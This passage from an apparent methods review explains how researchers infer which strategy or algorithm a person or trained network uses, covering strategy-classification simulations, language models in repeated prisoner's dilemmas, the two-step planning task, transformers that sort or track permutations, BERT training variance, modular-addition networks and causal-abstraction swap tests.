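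Strategies are also harder to identify in environments where they rarely predict different choices. In one of the three environments that Jekel and colleagues simulated, the cue validities were .90, .63, .60 and .57. Subtracting .50 from each gives weights of .40, .13, .10 and .07. The first weight exceeds the sum of the other three (.30), so take-the-best and the weighted additive rule can disagree only when the first cue ties. They disagree on just one of the 40 items, (0, +1, -1, -1), where the second cue's weight (.13) is less than the combined weight of the last two (.17). The odds of correctly identifying the strategy in this environment were about half those in the environment with validities of .80, .70, .60 and .55.

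Time and confidence offset most of the harm from poor items, but the simulation favoured these measures because it generated both from the same predictions that the method then used for classification. The researcher's theory of how long each strategy takes was therefore always correct. For a network that provides neither measure in a usable form, only the first row of the table applies.

### Ten rounds of cooperation

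In a repeated game, the "items" are the situations that arise during play, which the researcher may not control. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had commercial language models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. They compared each player's moves (cooperate or defect) with four standard rules that depend only on the previous round.

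| Previous round | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (first move) | C | C | C | D |
| Both cooperated | C | C | C | D |
| Only the other player defected | C | D | D | D |
| Only this player defected | C | C | D | D |
| Both defected | C | D | C | D |

Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of these rules equally well, and a thousand rounds would too, because only the first two rows ever apply.

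A single defection by the opponent would be enough to tell the three rules apart. Suppose a scripted opponent cooperates in every round except round 5. In round 6, a player who always cooperates still cooperates, while tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift both defect. The opponent cooperates again in round 6, so the fourth row applies to both of those rules in round 7, when tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and win-stay-lose-shift defects again. These two moves separate all three rules if the player makes no errors, and a few repetitions would deal with occasional errors. A copy of the same model can't serve as the scripted opponent because telling it when to defect would change the game.

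Han and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by reporting every rule that fitted. A trained classifier then ranked those rules but could not overturn an exact match. Across 24,000 players' games, including those of a sixth model, about 23% fitted exactly one rule, 17% fitted several, and the remaining 60% fitted none.

### Errors that grow as the evidence weakens

Good items and a complete candidate set don't help if the method assumes the wrong pattern of errors. Bröder and Schiffer's classification assumes a constant error rate. When simulated agents follow the weighted additive rule and err at a constant rate of 10%, it correctly classifies about 99% of them.

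One agent described earlier errs more often when the weighted sum is close to zero, with error rates of about 12%, 40% and 23% on the three item types. Its strategy and the candidate set are the same as in the previous case. In a simulation of 1,000 such agents, each making 30 choices per item type, the method identified the correct strategy for fewer than 30%. It left 67% unclassified and misclassified the other 3.5% as using take-the-best or the equal-weight rule.

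The method usually fails here by giving no label. The average error rate is about 25%, below the 30% ceiling, so most of the unclassified agents must have failed the test of absolute fit. When the method does give a label, it is right about 89% of the time. A researcher who reported only the classified agents would describe them fairly accurately but miss two-thirds of the people or models using the rule.

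The repair described earlier, which constrains only the order of the error rates, solves most of this problem. In another simulation with 30 choices per item type, it identified the correct strategy for 99.2% of these agents, and for between 93% and 99.7% of the agents using each of the other strategies. Telling the two versions of the weighted additive rule apart takes more data. The repair identified the correct version 85% of the time with 30 choices per item type, 92% with 50 and 96% with 100.

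The difference also appears in people. When 79 participants each made 96 choices on items of these three types, the constant-error method left more than a third of the participants unclassified, while the repaired method left three.

Neither version accounts for how language models depart from a strategy. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, so its departures come from something in the item, such as the cover story or the order of the options, and not from random slips. A model might follow take-the-best on every loan application and depart from it on every question about cities. A recovery simulation that reverses choices independently is too optimistic for such a model, because 30 answers that share one cover story contain less information than 30 independent ones. Reversing the choices for a whole cover story at once would be more realistic.

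### A strategy missing from the list

If none of the listed strategies fits the model's output, the assumptions about error may be wrong or the true strategy may be missing from the list, and the output may not show which. A missing strategy is more dangerous when it resembles a listed one, because the listed one may then appear to fit.

A model may use a strategy that isn't among the candidates, such as an equal-weight rule that ignores the best cue. On the item types (+1, +1, -1, 0), (+1, -1, -1, 0) and (+1, 0, 0, -1), this variant guesses, chooses B and chooses B, while the ordinary equal-weight rule chooses A, chooses B and guesses. In a simulation of 1,000 agents using the variant, a comparison among the four usual candidates classified 93% as "equal-weight" and 7% as "guessing". The "equal-weight" label is partly right, but it doesn't show that these agents ignore the most valid cue.

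Adding the baseline model from the test of absolute fit as a fifth candidate almost eliminated the problem. The baseline best described 99.9% of the variant agents, so these agents received no label. The recovery rate for agents whose strategy was on the list fell only slightly, from 97.4% to 96.8%.

This example also shows why an identification rate differs from the probability that a label is correct. Suppose half of a group of agents use the ordinary equal-weight rule and half use the variant. Without the baseline, about 97% of the ordinary agents and 93% of the variant agents get the label "equal-weight". The identification rate for the equal-weight rule is high, but only about 51% of the agents with that label use the ordinary rule.

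The same problem arises with real models in the games of Han and colleagues. Their classifier was 98.5% accurate on simulated players who made errors on up to 5% of moves, 93.6% at 10% and 81.1% at 20%. When applied to language models, it labelled 2,277 players' games as tit-for-tat, but no standard rule fitted the moves exactly in 94.6% of them. The same was true of 97.1% of the games it labelled as win-stay-lose-shift.

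An exact match is a strict standard, since a tit-for-tat player who errs on 10% of moves will break the rule at least once in 65% of ten-round games. But at the smallest and largest payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano broke even the nearest rule about twice per game. That is the highest noise level at which Han and colleagues had tested the classifier. They treat its labels as descriptions of what the play resembles, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

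There is also direct evidence that the list of four rules was incomplete. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by a constant between .01 and 1,000, which leaves the game the same in standard theory. None of the four rules takes the payoffs as an input, but Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its moves when the payoffs were multiplied by .01 and in 91% when they were doubled. The share of its games labelled "always defect" fell from 66.5% to 3.8%. Grok's procedure must therefore respond to the size of the numbers or to how they are written. A researcher who had tested it at only one scale would have reported a strategy that held only for that scale.

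### Planning and habit in the two-step task

A test of fit can reveal that a strategy is missing from the candidates only if that strategy produces different choices from every candidate. The best-known case where a missing strategy produces the same choices as a candidate involves planning.

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A *model-free* learner forms habits by repeating actions that led to reward and dropping those that didn't. A *model-based* learner works out where each action leads and how good each outcome is, then plans. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the *two-step task* in 2011 to tell these two kinds of learner apart.

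In a common version, the player chooses between a spaceship to planet X and one to planet Y. Each ship usually reaches its own planet but sometimes lands on the other. The player sometimes finds treasure after landing. The informative trials are those with a rare landing. Suppose the player took ship X, landed on Y and found treasure there. A player following a simple habit would take ship X again because it led to treasure. A player who plans would switch to ship Y because it is more likely to return to planet Y.

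| After taking ship X | Simple habit | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landed on X, treasure | Stay | Stay |
| Landed on X, nothing | Switch | Switch |
| Landed on Y, treasure | Stay | Switch |
| Landed on Y, nothing | Switch | Stay |

The simple habit responds only to the reward, while the planner's response to a reward depends on whether the transition was common or rare. Researchers treat this reward-by-transition pattern as the distinguishing sign of planning.

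In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) found the full planning pattern in a network they had trained with a purely model-free algorithm. Their task had the same structure without the story. In each ten-trial episode, one destination gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each first choice led to its usual destination 75% of the time. The better destination changed at random between episodes, while the routes stayed the same. The network had a memory and received its last action and reward as inputs. It showed the planning pattern after the researchers had frozen its weights, when it could adapt within an episode only through its internal state. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

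The network may still not have planned anything. In the language of the spaceship story, consider a table with four entries:

- treasure on X: take ship X
- nothing on X: take ship Y
- treasure on Y: take ship Y
- nothing on Y: take ship X

These entries match every row of the planning column, but the table doesn't include how reliable the ships are, and using it requires no looking ahead. A model-free learner can learn the table by trial and error, as long as it treats the last landing and its result as its current situation. For example, after treasure on planet X on the first trial, ship X leads to treasure on the second trial 66% of the time and ship Y 34%, so over many episodes the learner forms the habit of taking ship X in that situation.

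The table is also a good strategy. From the second trial on, a player using it finds treasure 66% of the time, compared with 58% for a player who stays with a ship after finding treasure and switches after finding none. A player who always took the ship to the better planet would find treasure 70% of the time.

A player with a longer memory can do even better by keeping a score. The score rises by one for each treasure on X or empty visit to Y, and falls by one for each treasure on Y or empty visit to X. Each outcome changes the odds by a factor of nine, so the odds that X is the better planet are 9 to the power of the score. The best possible policy in this task is therefore to take ship X when the score is positive and ship Y when it is negative. There is no reason to explore, because a visit to either planet is equally informative. A player who follows this policy makes the same choice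 as a perfect planner after every possible history, so their choices cannot distinguish them, just as choices cannot distinguish take-the-best from the weighted sum with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1.

In a 2015 paper on "sophisticated habits", Akam, Costa and Dayan made the general point that a model-free system with a suitable representation of its situation can produce the pattern attributed to planning. Wang and colleagues cite this result and suspect that their own network works this way.

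The alternative explanation also applies to language models. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran the spaceship version 200 times with 20 rounds each. Each ship reached its own planet 70% of the time. After a rare landing, GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same ship again if it had found treasure, and more likely to if it had not. They concluded that GPT-3 was using a deliberate, model-based approach.

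But the ships in that task were bound for named planets, so a model that picks whichever planet's name last appeared with treasure would behave the same way. Such word association is plausible. In another experiment by Binz and Schulz, GPT-3 tended to repeat options it had seen more often, which they attributed partly to its training in predicting text. It also gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions of a well-known test of deliberate thinking. Binz and Schulz warned that different prompts might change the results and that standard psychological tasks might be too easy to reveal much.

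*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) turned the task into a standard measurement. It gave seven psychological experiments to 35 language models and used the two-step task to score "model-basedness", with 0 for a random agent and 1 for the average person. Commercial models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Scores also rose with model size. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that model-basedness emerges in models that perform well.

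The scores are useful for comparing behaviour, but this interpretation has the same weakness. In the version with 90% and 10% payoffs, the four-entry table earns more than the simple habit and also shows the planning pattern. Models that perform better would therefore tend to score higher on model-basedness even if none of them planned. The scores probably do show that better models connect rewards with destinations.

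To separate planning from such habits, a redesigned task has to change something built into the habit, most obviously the routes. Suppose the ships swap routes partway through, so that ship X now usually goes to planet Y. A planner can learn this just by watching where the ships land, and will change ships even if the treasure stays where it was. The score-keeping player will keep taking ship X whenever planet X looks better. In a network with frozen weights, further experience would not correct this habit.

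A language model allows a simpler test, because the researcher can announce the swap in the prompt. If the model changes ships on the next trial, before it has seen any flights on the new routes, it can't be relying only on a table of past outcomes. Running the same history with and without the announcement gives a counterfactual pair. The options should have neutral labels so that the model can't choose by matching planet names.

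Changing the routes no longer shows whether a network is planning if it has trained on many episodes with swaps. It could then learn to keep a second score for the routes and choose its ship by combining the two scores. But such a network would be tracking where the ships go and which planet is better, which are the two things a planner needs, so whether to call its procedure a habit would be largely a question of terminology. Wang and colleagues expect networks trained on varied but structured tasks to end up in a grey area between habit learning and planning.

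### What an identification rate depends on

Each of these percentages depends on the candidate strategies, the items and the kind of noise, so none is a general failure rate for diagnosing trained models from behaviour. The same method correctly identified 99% of weighted additive agents with one kind of error and under 30% with another. Every simulated agent also used a strategy from the list, except in the simulation of the unlisted equal-weight variant, but nobody knows how often trained models do. If the items and noise are realistic, the rate of correct identification from a complete list is best treated as an upper limit, because agents with unlisted strategies can never receive the right label.

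A recovery simulation is most useful when researchers build it for their own study. Wang and colleagues ran a check of this kind on another of their networks, which chose between two slot machines whose odds changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. They described its choices with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward - old estimate)

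The fitted learning rate α was higher when the odds changed quickly. To check that the analysis hadn't created this result, the researchers applied it to a simulated learner with a fixed α of .5. The analysis recovered the fixed rate and found no benefit in letting it vary, so the network seemed to adjust its speed of learning. Allowing for random lapses further improved the fit to the network's choices, which the researchers took as a sign that its algorithm wasn't exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

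Under favourable conditions, behaviour can identify the strategy perfectly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, simulated rock-paper-scissors games with 19 possible players. Sixteen chose their moves with fixed frequencies. Of the other three, one copied the opponent's last move, one played the move that would have beaten it, and one played the move that would have lost to it. A maximum-likelihood check that scored every candidate on the full record of moves identified the players correctly in 100% of cases, whether the games had 100 rounds or 1,000.

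It helped that the list was complete, the reactive players never made errors and even the shortest games were long. A player who chose at random would have a one in 3⁹⁹ chance of matching the copying rule in all 99 rounds after the first.

The perfect score for the fixed-frequency players is harder to explain. One of them plays rock, paper and scissors 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, and another plays them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. If the moves were independent draws, the first player's record would fit the second player's frequencies better than its own in about 11% of 100-round games. The simulated sequences may therefore have stayed closer to the intended frequencies than independent draws would, which would make the test easier than it looks.

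The language models did much worse with the same records. The researchers asked seven of them to name the players. A longer history generally didn't help and often lowered their accuracy. This is a reason to classify strategies with an explicit statistical method instead of asking a language model.

Some of the models also had to continue the game for another 1,000 rounds. In 282 cases a model had misidentified a player's strategy, and in 41.8% of these the model's move frequencies were still within two percentage points of the correct ones (measured as half the sum of the differences over the three moves). A player who copies an opponent will play rock as often as the opponent does, so only the order of the moves can show that the player is copying.

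## Networks that match in accuracy but run different algorithms

The agents in the recovery simulations followed strategies that researchers had programmed. Trained networks can develop different strategies without anyone planning it, even when they share a design, training data and accuracy.

Sorting is the clearest example so far. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to put 16 different whole numbers in ascending order. The networks had two layers, although one is enough for the task. Each layer has an attention step, which lets every position draw information from earlier positions. The training runs differed only in their random starting weights, and the trained networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly.

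The researchers then ablated the second attention layer, removing its contribution and running the rest of the network without it. Some networks sorted as well as before. In nearly all the others, the share of correctly sorted lists fell to about zero. Removing the first attention layer broke all of the networks. Gatmiry and colleagues call a network single-stage if it can sort without the second attention layer and two-stage if it can't.

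The two types also behave differently, mainly on lists longer than those in training. Two-stage networks sort much longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage networks make more mistakes as the lists grow. Both types would get the same score on a test of random lists of 16.

### Why consecutive numbers expose the difference

The networks write out the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they have to find the next larger number in the input. In a single-stage network, attention spreads over several numbers slightly above the current one, and later parts of the network seem to pick the right one from this set. That is easier when the candidates are far apart. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted order is

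(N + 1)/(K + 1)

With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. In a list of 256, every gap is 1.

A shuffled list of the numbers from 101 to 116 is therefore as crowded as a very long list but has the same length as the training lists. Single-stage networks fail to sort such lists, and two-stage networks succeed. These lists can distinguish the two kinds of network, but random testing would almost certainly never produce one. Only about one random list in 4 × 10²² consists entirely of consecutive numbers, and each network was trained on about 250 million lists.

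Two-stage networks seem to cope because their layers have different roles. With the second attention layer removed, most of them still found the next number when it was only 1 higher, so the first layer can handle small gaps alone. The second layer matters more for large gaps. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced its attention onto a chosen number, the network output that number nearly every time. They also think the first layer provides an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. In support of this, shifting the first layer's attention to higher numbers also shifted the second layer's attention higher, though only up to a point.

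Training on longer lists helped single-stage networks sort consecutive numbers, and those trained on lists of 64 did so perfectly. But as the training lists got longer, the largest gap that either type of network could cross got smaller.

### Steering the outcome, and a task where it reverses

Which type emerges depends heavily on the size of the starting weights. When both layers started at the same scale (.010), 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to .013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to .012 instead. This may be because the layer with larger weights learns faster at the start. If the first layer solves the task before the second has developed, the second may remain unused. The task also matters, since nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers ran from 1 to 64, and most were two-stage when they ran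 to 512.

For their second task, Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same design to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some networks again needed the second attention layer and some didn't, but the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. Using both layers is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has learned the "real" algorithm rather than a shortcut.

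The explanation again lies in which inputs become common as lists grow. Two-stage networks fail when many values lie close to the minimum. The average spacing between values is about 240 in a list of 16 but only about 8 in a list of 512, so this happens more often in long lists. Single-stage networks handle crowding better but have more trouble with repeated values. Attention gives each number a weight proportional to e^s, where s is its score. If the minimum has score s₁ and there are n copies of the runner-up with score s₂, the minimum outweighs all the copies together only if

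s₁ - s₂ > ln n

Ten copies require a lead of 2.3. The researchers suggest that a second layer helps create such a lead, which helps with repeats but evidently not with crowding.

Ablation is convenient for grouping many networks because the researcher doesn't need to guess their algorithms first. However, it shows only which parts a network needs, so one group can contain several algorithms. For instance, some two-stage sorting networks needed the second layer even for gaps of 1. In a third task, which was to pay out a sum in coins by always taking the largest coin that fits, the networks formed more of a continuous range than two groups. A label such as "single-stage" also doesn't have a fixed meaning across designs. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads (units that attend separately) instead of one, even the single-stage networks could sort long lists.

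### Two ways to track a rearrangement

Both types of sorting network appear to search for the next number. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found two algorithms that differ more obviously, since one begins with a heuristic. They trained language models on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of the objects.

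The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 (2⁷ = 128).

The *parity-associative algorithm* first computes whether the final order is even or odd. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the final order is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. The model can therefore count the odd rearrangements in any order, which takes only a few layers. Three objects have six possible orders, three even and three odd, so parity leaves three candidates. The model then chooses among them with a pairwise procedure like the one above.

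Both algorithms give correct answers up to roughly the training length. Beyond some length, accuracy drops sharply, and the errors show which algorithm a model has learned. In parity-associative models, the order goes wrong at lengths where the parity is still right, while in associative models both go wrong at the same length. Recording only whether each answer is right would miss this difference. The associative models also tended to stay accurate on longer sequences.

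The internal evidence is consistent with the behaviour. Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small models that predict a given quantity from a network's internal state. Probes could recover the parity from early layers in parity-associative models, but only from the last layer or not at all in associative models. Attention also differed. In a parity-associative model tracking three objects, one head attended more to odd than to even rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in an associative model did so at more than 3% on the same task.

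Li and colleagues call these patterns necessary but not sufficient signs of the associative algorithm, because a model using a different algorithm could also show them. The patterns are still evidence against some alternatives, including the most obvious one, which is to apply the rearrangements one by one from left to right.

Size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-associative one if they started from scratch. In some cases, changing only the order of the training examples changed which algorithm a model learned. Training a model on another task first could also steer it toward one algorithm. Models that first trained on predicting parity then learned the parity-associative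 algorithm. Models that started from scratch and first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative one.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Researchers had seen the same problem in language models several years earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used for training in the HANS experiments. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

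On MNLI's test items, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. The results were very different on HANS, where word overlap misleads.

| HANS items on which the heuristic is wrong | Lowest | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped ("The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators") | 0% | 19% | 66% |
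| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A diagnosis of one copy is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two share a design, training data and nearly all of their starting weights. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't help much either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT on a different task, recognising paraphrases. The runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of items were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another set.

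A later result suggests that the variation reflects distinct types of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 copies into two groups by their scores on the word-overlap items. They got essentially the same two groups when they divided the copies by which low-error region they occupy in the space of possible weights.

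The usual names for these groups, "heuristic" and "generalising", are too strong. No copy scored above 4% on the passive items, including the one that got 66% of the swapped sentences right. That copy had learned something about subjects and objects, but hardly a general procedure for working out who did what to whom.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether networks have learned different algorithms concerns *modular addition*, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Clock hours work this way with 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find the remainder after dividing by 59. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, and the researchers described two ways of computing the sum from those points.

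The clock algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and doubles its angle. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at 15°, and doubling gives 30°, the same answer. The method fails when the two points are directly opposite each other. 9 and 3 have a different sum from 10 and 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, which has no angle.

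This weakness shows up in the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c for inputs a and b:

clock: cos(w(a + b - c))

pizza: |cos(w(a - b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b - c))

where w is the angle between successive numbers. The extra factor in the pizza score is 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls to 0 when they face each other. Networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers have different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network that was 100% accurate with all its circles was 32.8% accurate with one and 91.4% accurate with three.

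Zhong and colleagues measured how much a network's scores depend on the distance between its inputs. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 when the dependence is strong and close to 1 when there is none. It was .17 for their example pizza network and .85 for their example clock network. The algorithm a network learned depended largely on the design of its attention layer. Networks with fixed, uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm, while those with fully learnable attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. The transition between these extremes was fairly sharp, with some possible hybrids. All of these networks were 100% accurate. But only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all, so most of them fitted neither description.

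Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes this algorithm as a template. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates in its own way, and the network picks the candidate that the groups have in common.

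Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. If a network adds angles in its attention layer, as the clock does, the results should lie on the edge of a circle, whereas if it averages points, as the pizza does, they should fill a disc. They found the same disc in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of clock and pizza. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs, and found that neurons in networks with learnable attention responded to nearly the same combinations of inputs as those in networks with uniform attention.

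This is strong evidence against the original description of the clock networks. The evidence that the two kinds of network are nearly identical is weaker. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures tests whether small changes to the representations of the two inputs affect the output in the same way. On this measure, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a statistical distance of .77 between the two attention designs, where 0 would mean no difference. That is more than half the largest distance between any two designs, which was 1.38. The networks with learnable attention also contained a few neurons that responded to the sum itself, as the clock algorithm would require.

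### When two mechanisms count as two strategies

This dispute is partly factual and partly about how abstractly to describe an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, which visits everything one step away from a starting point, then everything two steps away, and so on. Programmers call breadth-first search one algorithm regardless of which data structure implements it.

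A description of a network's strategy can be too abstract or too detailed. "Repeatedly find the next larger number" describes both kinds of sorting network, even though only one of them works on long lists. A description that specified the exact weights would give every network its own strategy, since any two training runs end with different weights.

A more useful test is whether two mechanisms give different answers under conditions that matter for the question. The sorting networks pass easily because they give different answers on consecutive numbers. The permutation trackers also pass easily because they make different errors on long sequences. Take-the-best and the 8-4-2-1 sum pass if some of the cues may be ratings.

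Clock and pizza networks are harder to tell apart by testing them on unfamiliar inputs, because both kinds correctly answer all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs. But when Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, the pizza network failed completely at certain distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on distance. This difference matters to someone who plans to compress or edit the network, but not to someone who only wants the sum.

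### What independently trained networks share

Other recent work emphasises what networks have in common. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for a small part of a network's internal state that is enough to perform a whole task. The method selects directions in that state that both vary strongly between inputs and strongly affect the output. These directions form a core if the network still performs well using only them and drops to about chance without them.

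Schiffman first trained three networks to predict sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each network had a three-dimensional core. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, yet they carried the same information once Schiffman allowed for a change of coordinates. This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because only the current symbol matters and the differences among four symbols span at most three dimensions, so any good predictor could end up with such a core. In three networks trained on modular addition, all the cores used rotations, but which rotations they used varied between networks. Clock and pizza networks would probably look alike at this level too.

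Schiffman found that in six language models from four families, ranging from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. In one case, reversing that direction lowered the probability that "is" would follow "The key next to the cabinets" from .51 to .01 and raised the probability of "are" from .06 to .75.

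This shows that the models use the same intermediate quantity, the grammatical number of the subject, but not that they compute it in the same way. One model could parse the sentence and another could use the number of the first noun, and both could store the result along a singular-plural direction. Telling them apart would require sentences such as "Next to the cabinets is the key", where the first noun isn't the subject.

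Schiffman's other language task provides better evidence of a shared procedure because it links two steps. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". All six models did this using one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence. For each model, Schiffman fitted a linear map from the first core to the second. When he changed the first core, the model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second, and a map fitted to another model still predicted 60% on average.

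The evidence of shared cores is compatible with the evidence of divergence, since networks can hold the same quantities and still compute them differently or fail on different inputs. Three training runs are also too few to show that a task has only one solution. If 26% of networks are two-stage, as in the sorting experiment with equal starting scales, three runs will all be of the same type 42% of the time. It takes ten runs to have a 95% chance of seeing both types.

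## Testing a candidate strategy on a model's internals

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network reaches its answer through the steps of a particular strategy. Researchers change an intermediate quantity in both the strategy and the network, then check whether the two still give the same answer. The ablations of the sorting networks and the probes for parity do not show that a network follows such steps.

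Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It has three steps:

1. Write the strategy as a graph of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third. The graph then has one intermediate variable, the partial sum S = x + y, and its output is S + z.
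2. Propose where the network stores each intermediate variable, for example in a certain group of neurons (the network's individual units). This proposal is the alignment map.
3. Run the network on one input, the *source*, and record the state of those neurons. Then run it on another input, the *base*, but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded state and let the network finish. Make the same replacement in the graph and compare the outputs.

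Step 3 is an *interchange intervention*, or swap for short. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the graph, S changes from 3 to 9, so the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, those neurons acted as the partial sum. If it still outputs 6, the swap had no effect, and if it outputs 15, the neurons carried the source's whole total. The prediction of 12 comes from the strategy and not from the rules of the task, since 12 is the wrong answer for both inputs.

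One match could be luck, so the researcher repeats the swap for many pairs of inputs and calculates the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the output the strategy predicts) / (all swaps)

If accuracy is 100% for every intermediate variable, all these swaps have the same effect in the strategy and in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher first decides what algorithm to test and then looks for where the network might carry it out.

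A probe can't replace the swap, because a network can represent a quantity without using it. In the adding network, the neurons that hold x + y might also hold a copy of z. A probe would detect the copy but wouldn't show whether the network uses it. The swap tests this, because overwriting those neurons moves the source run's z = 6 into the base run along with the partial sum. If the network then outputs 12, it must have taken z = 3 from somewhere else and not used the copy.

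### A swap between two items

Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule can both process cues 1 and 2 before cues 3 and 4. The partial result after the first two cues is A, B or undecided for take-the-best, and the sum of the first two terms for the weighted additive rule with raw validities. The next table shows the effect of moving this partial result from one item to another.

| | Take-the-best: partial result | Take-the-best: choice | Weighted additive: partial result | Weighted additive: choice |
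| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source (+1, -1, 0, 0) | A | A | +.10 | A (+.10) |
| Base (0, 0, -1, 0) | undecided | B | 0 | B (-.70) |
| Base with the source's partial result | A | A | +.10 | B (.10 - .70 = -.60) |

The rules agree on the source and on the base but disagree after the swap. If the network switches from B to A, that supports take-the-best. If it stays at B, the result is harder to interpret, because the weighted additive rule predicts B, but the network would also stay at B if the researcher had overwritten neurons that play no part in the decision.

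A second swap solves this problem. With the same source and the base (+1, 0, -1, 0), both rules choose A before the swap. After it, take-the-best still predicts A, but the weighted sum falls from +.20 to -.60, so the weighted additive rule predicts B. Each rule now predicts a change of choice in one of the two swaps.

Both swaps produce the same combination of cues as the ordinary item (+1, -1, -1, 0), which separates the two rules equally well and requires no access to the network's internals. But testing the ordinary item shows only which rule the network's choice matches, while successful swaps show that the network computes a result for the first two cues, stores it in a particular place and uses it to decide.

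The researcher also needs to choose swaps for which the two rules predict different outputs. If bases and sources are drawn at random from the 81 items, the recombined cues also form a random item, and the two rules agree on most items. Even if a network used take-the-best perfectly and stored its partial result exactly where the researcher looks, take-the-best would score 100% but the weighted additive rule would still score about 86%.

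### Values that no input produces

With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the two rules agree on every item. Natural swaps can't separate them either, because a swap between two real inputs only recombines their cues into a third item. The partial sum for cues 1 and 2 is 0, ±4, ±8 or ±12, and the last two cues contribute at most 3, so they can't reverse its sign.

The researcher could separate them only by writing in a value that no input produces. On the base (0, 0, -1, -1), the last two cues contribute -3. Setting the partial sum to +1, perhaps by moving the internal state a quarter of the way from its position for 0 to its position for +4, gives a total of -2, so the weighted additive rule predicts B. A network that uses only which option the first two cues favour would answer A. But training did not shape the network's response to a state it has never been in, so either answer could be an accident.

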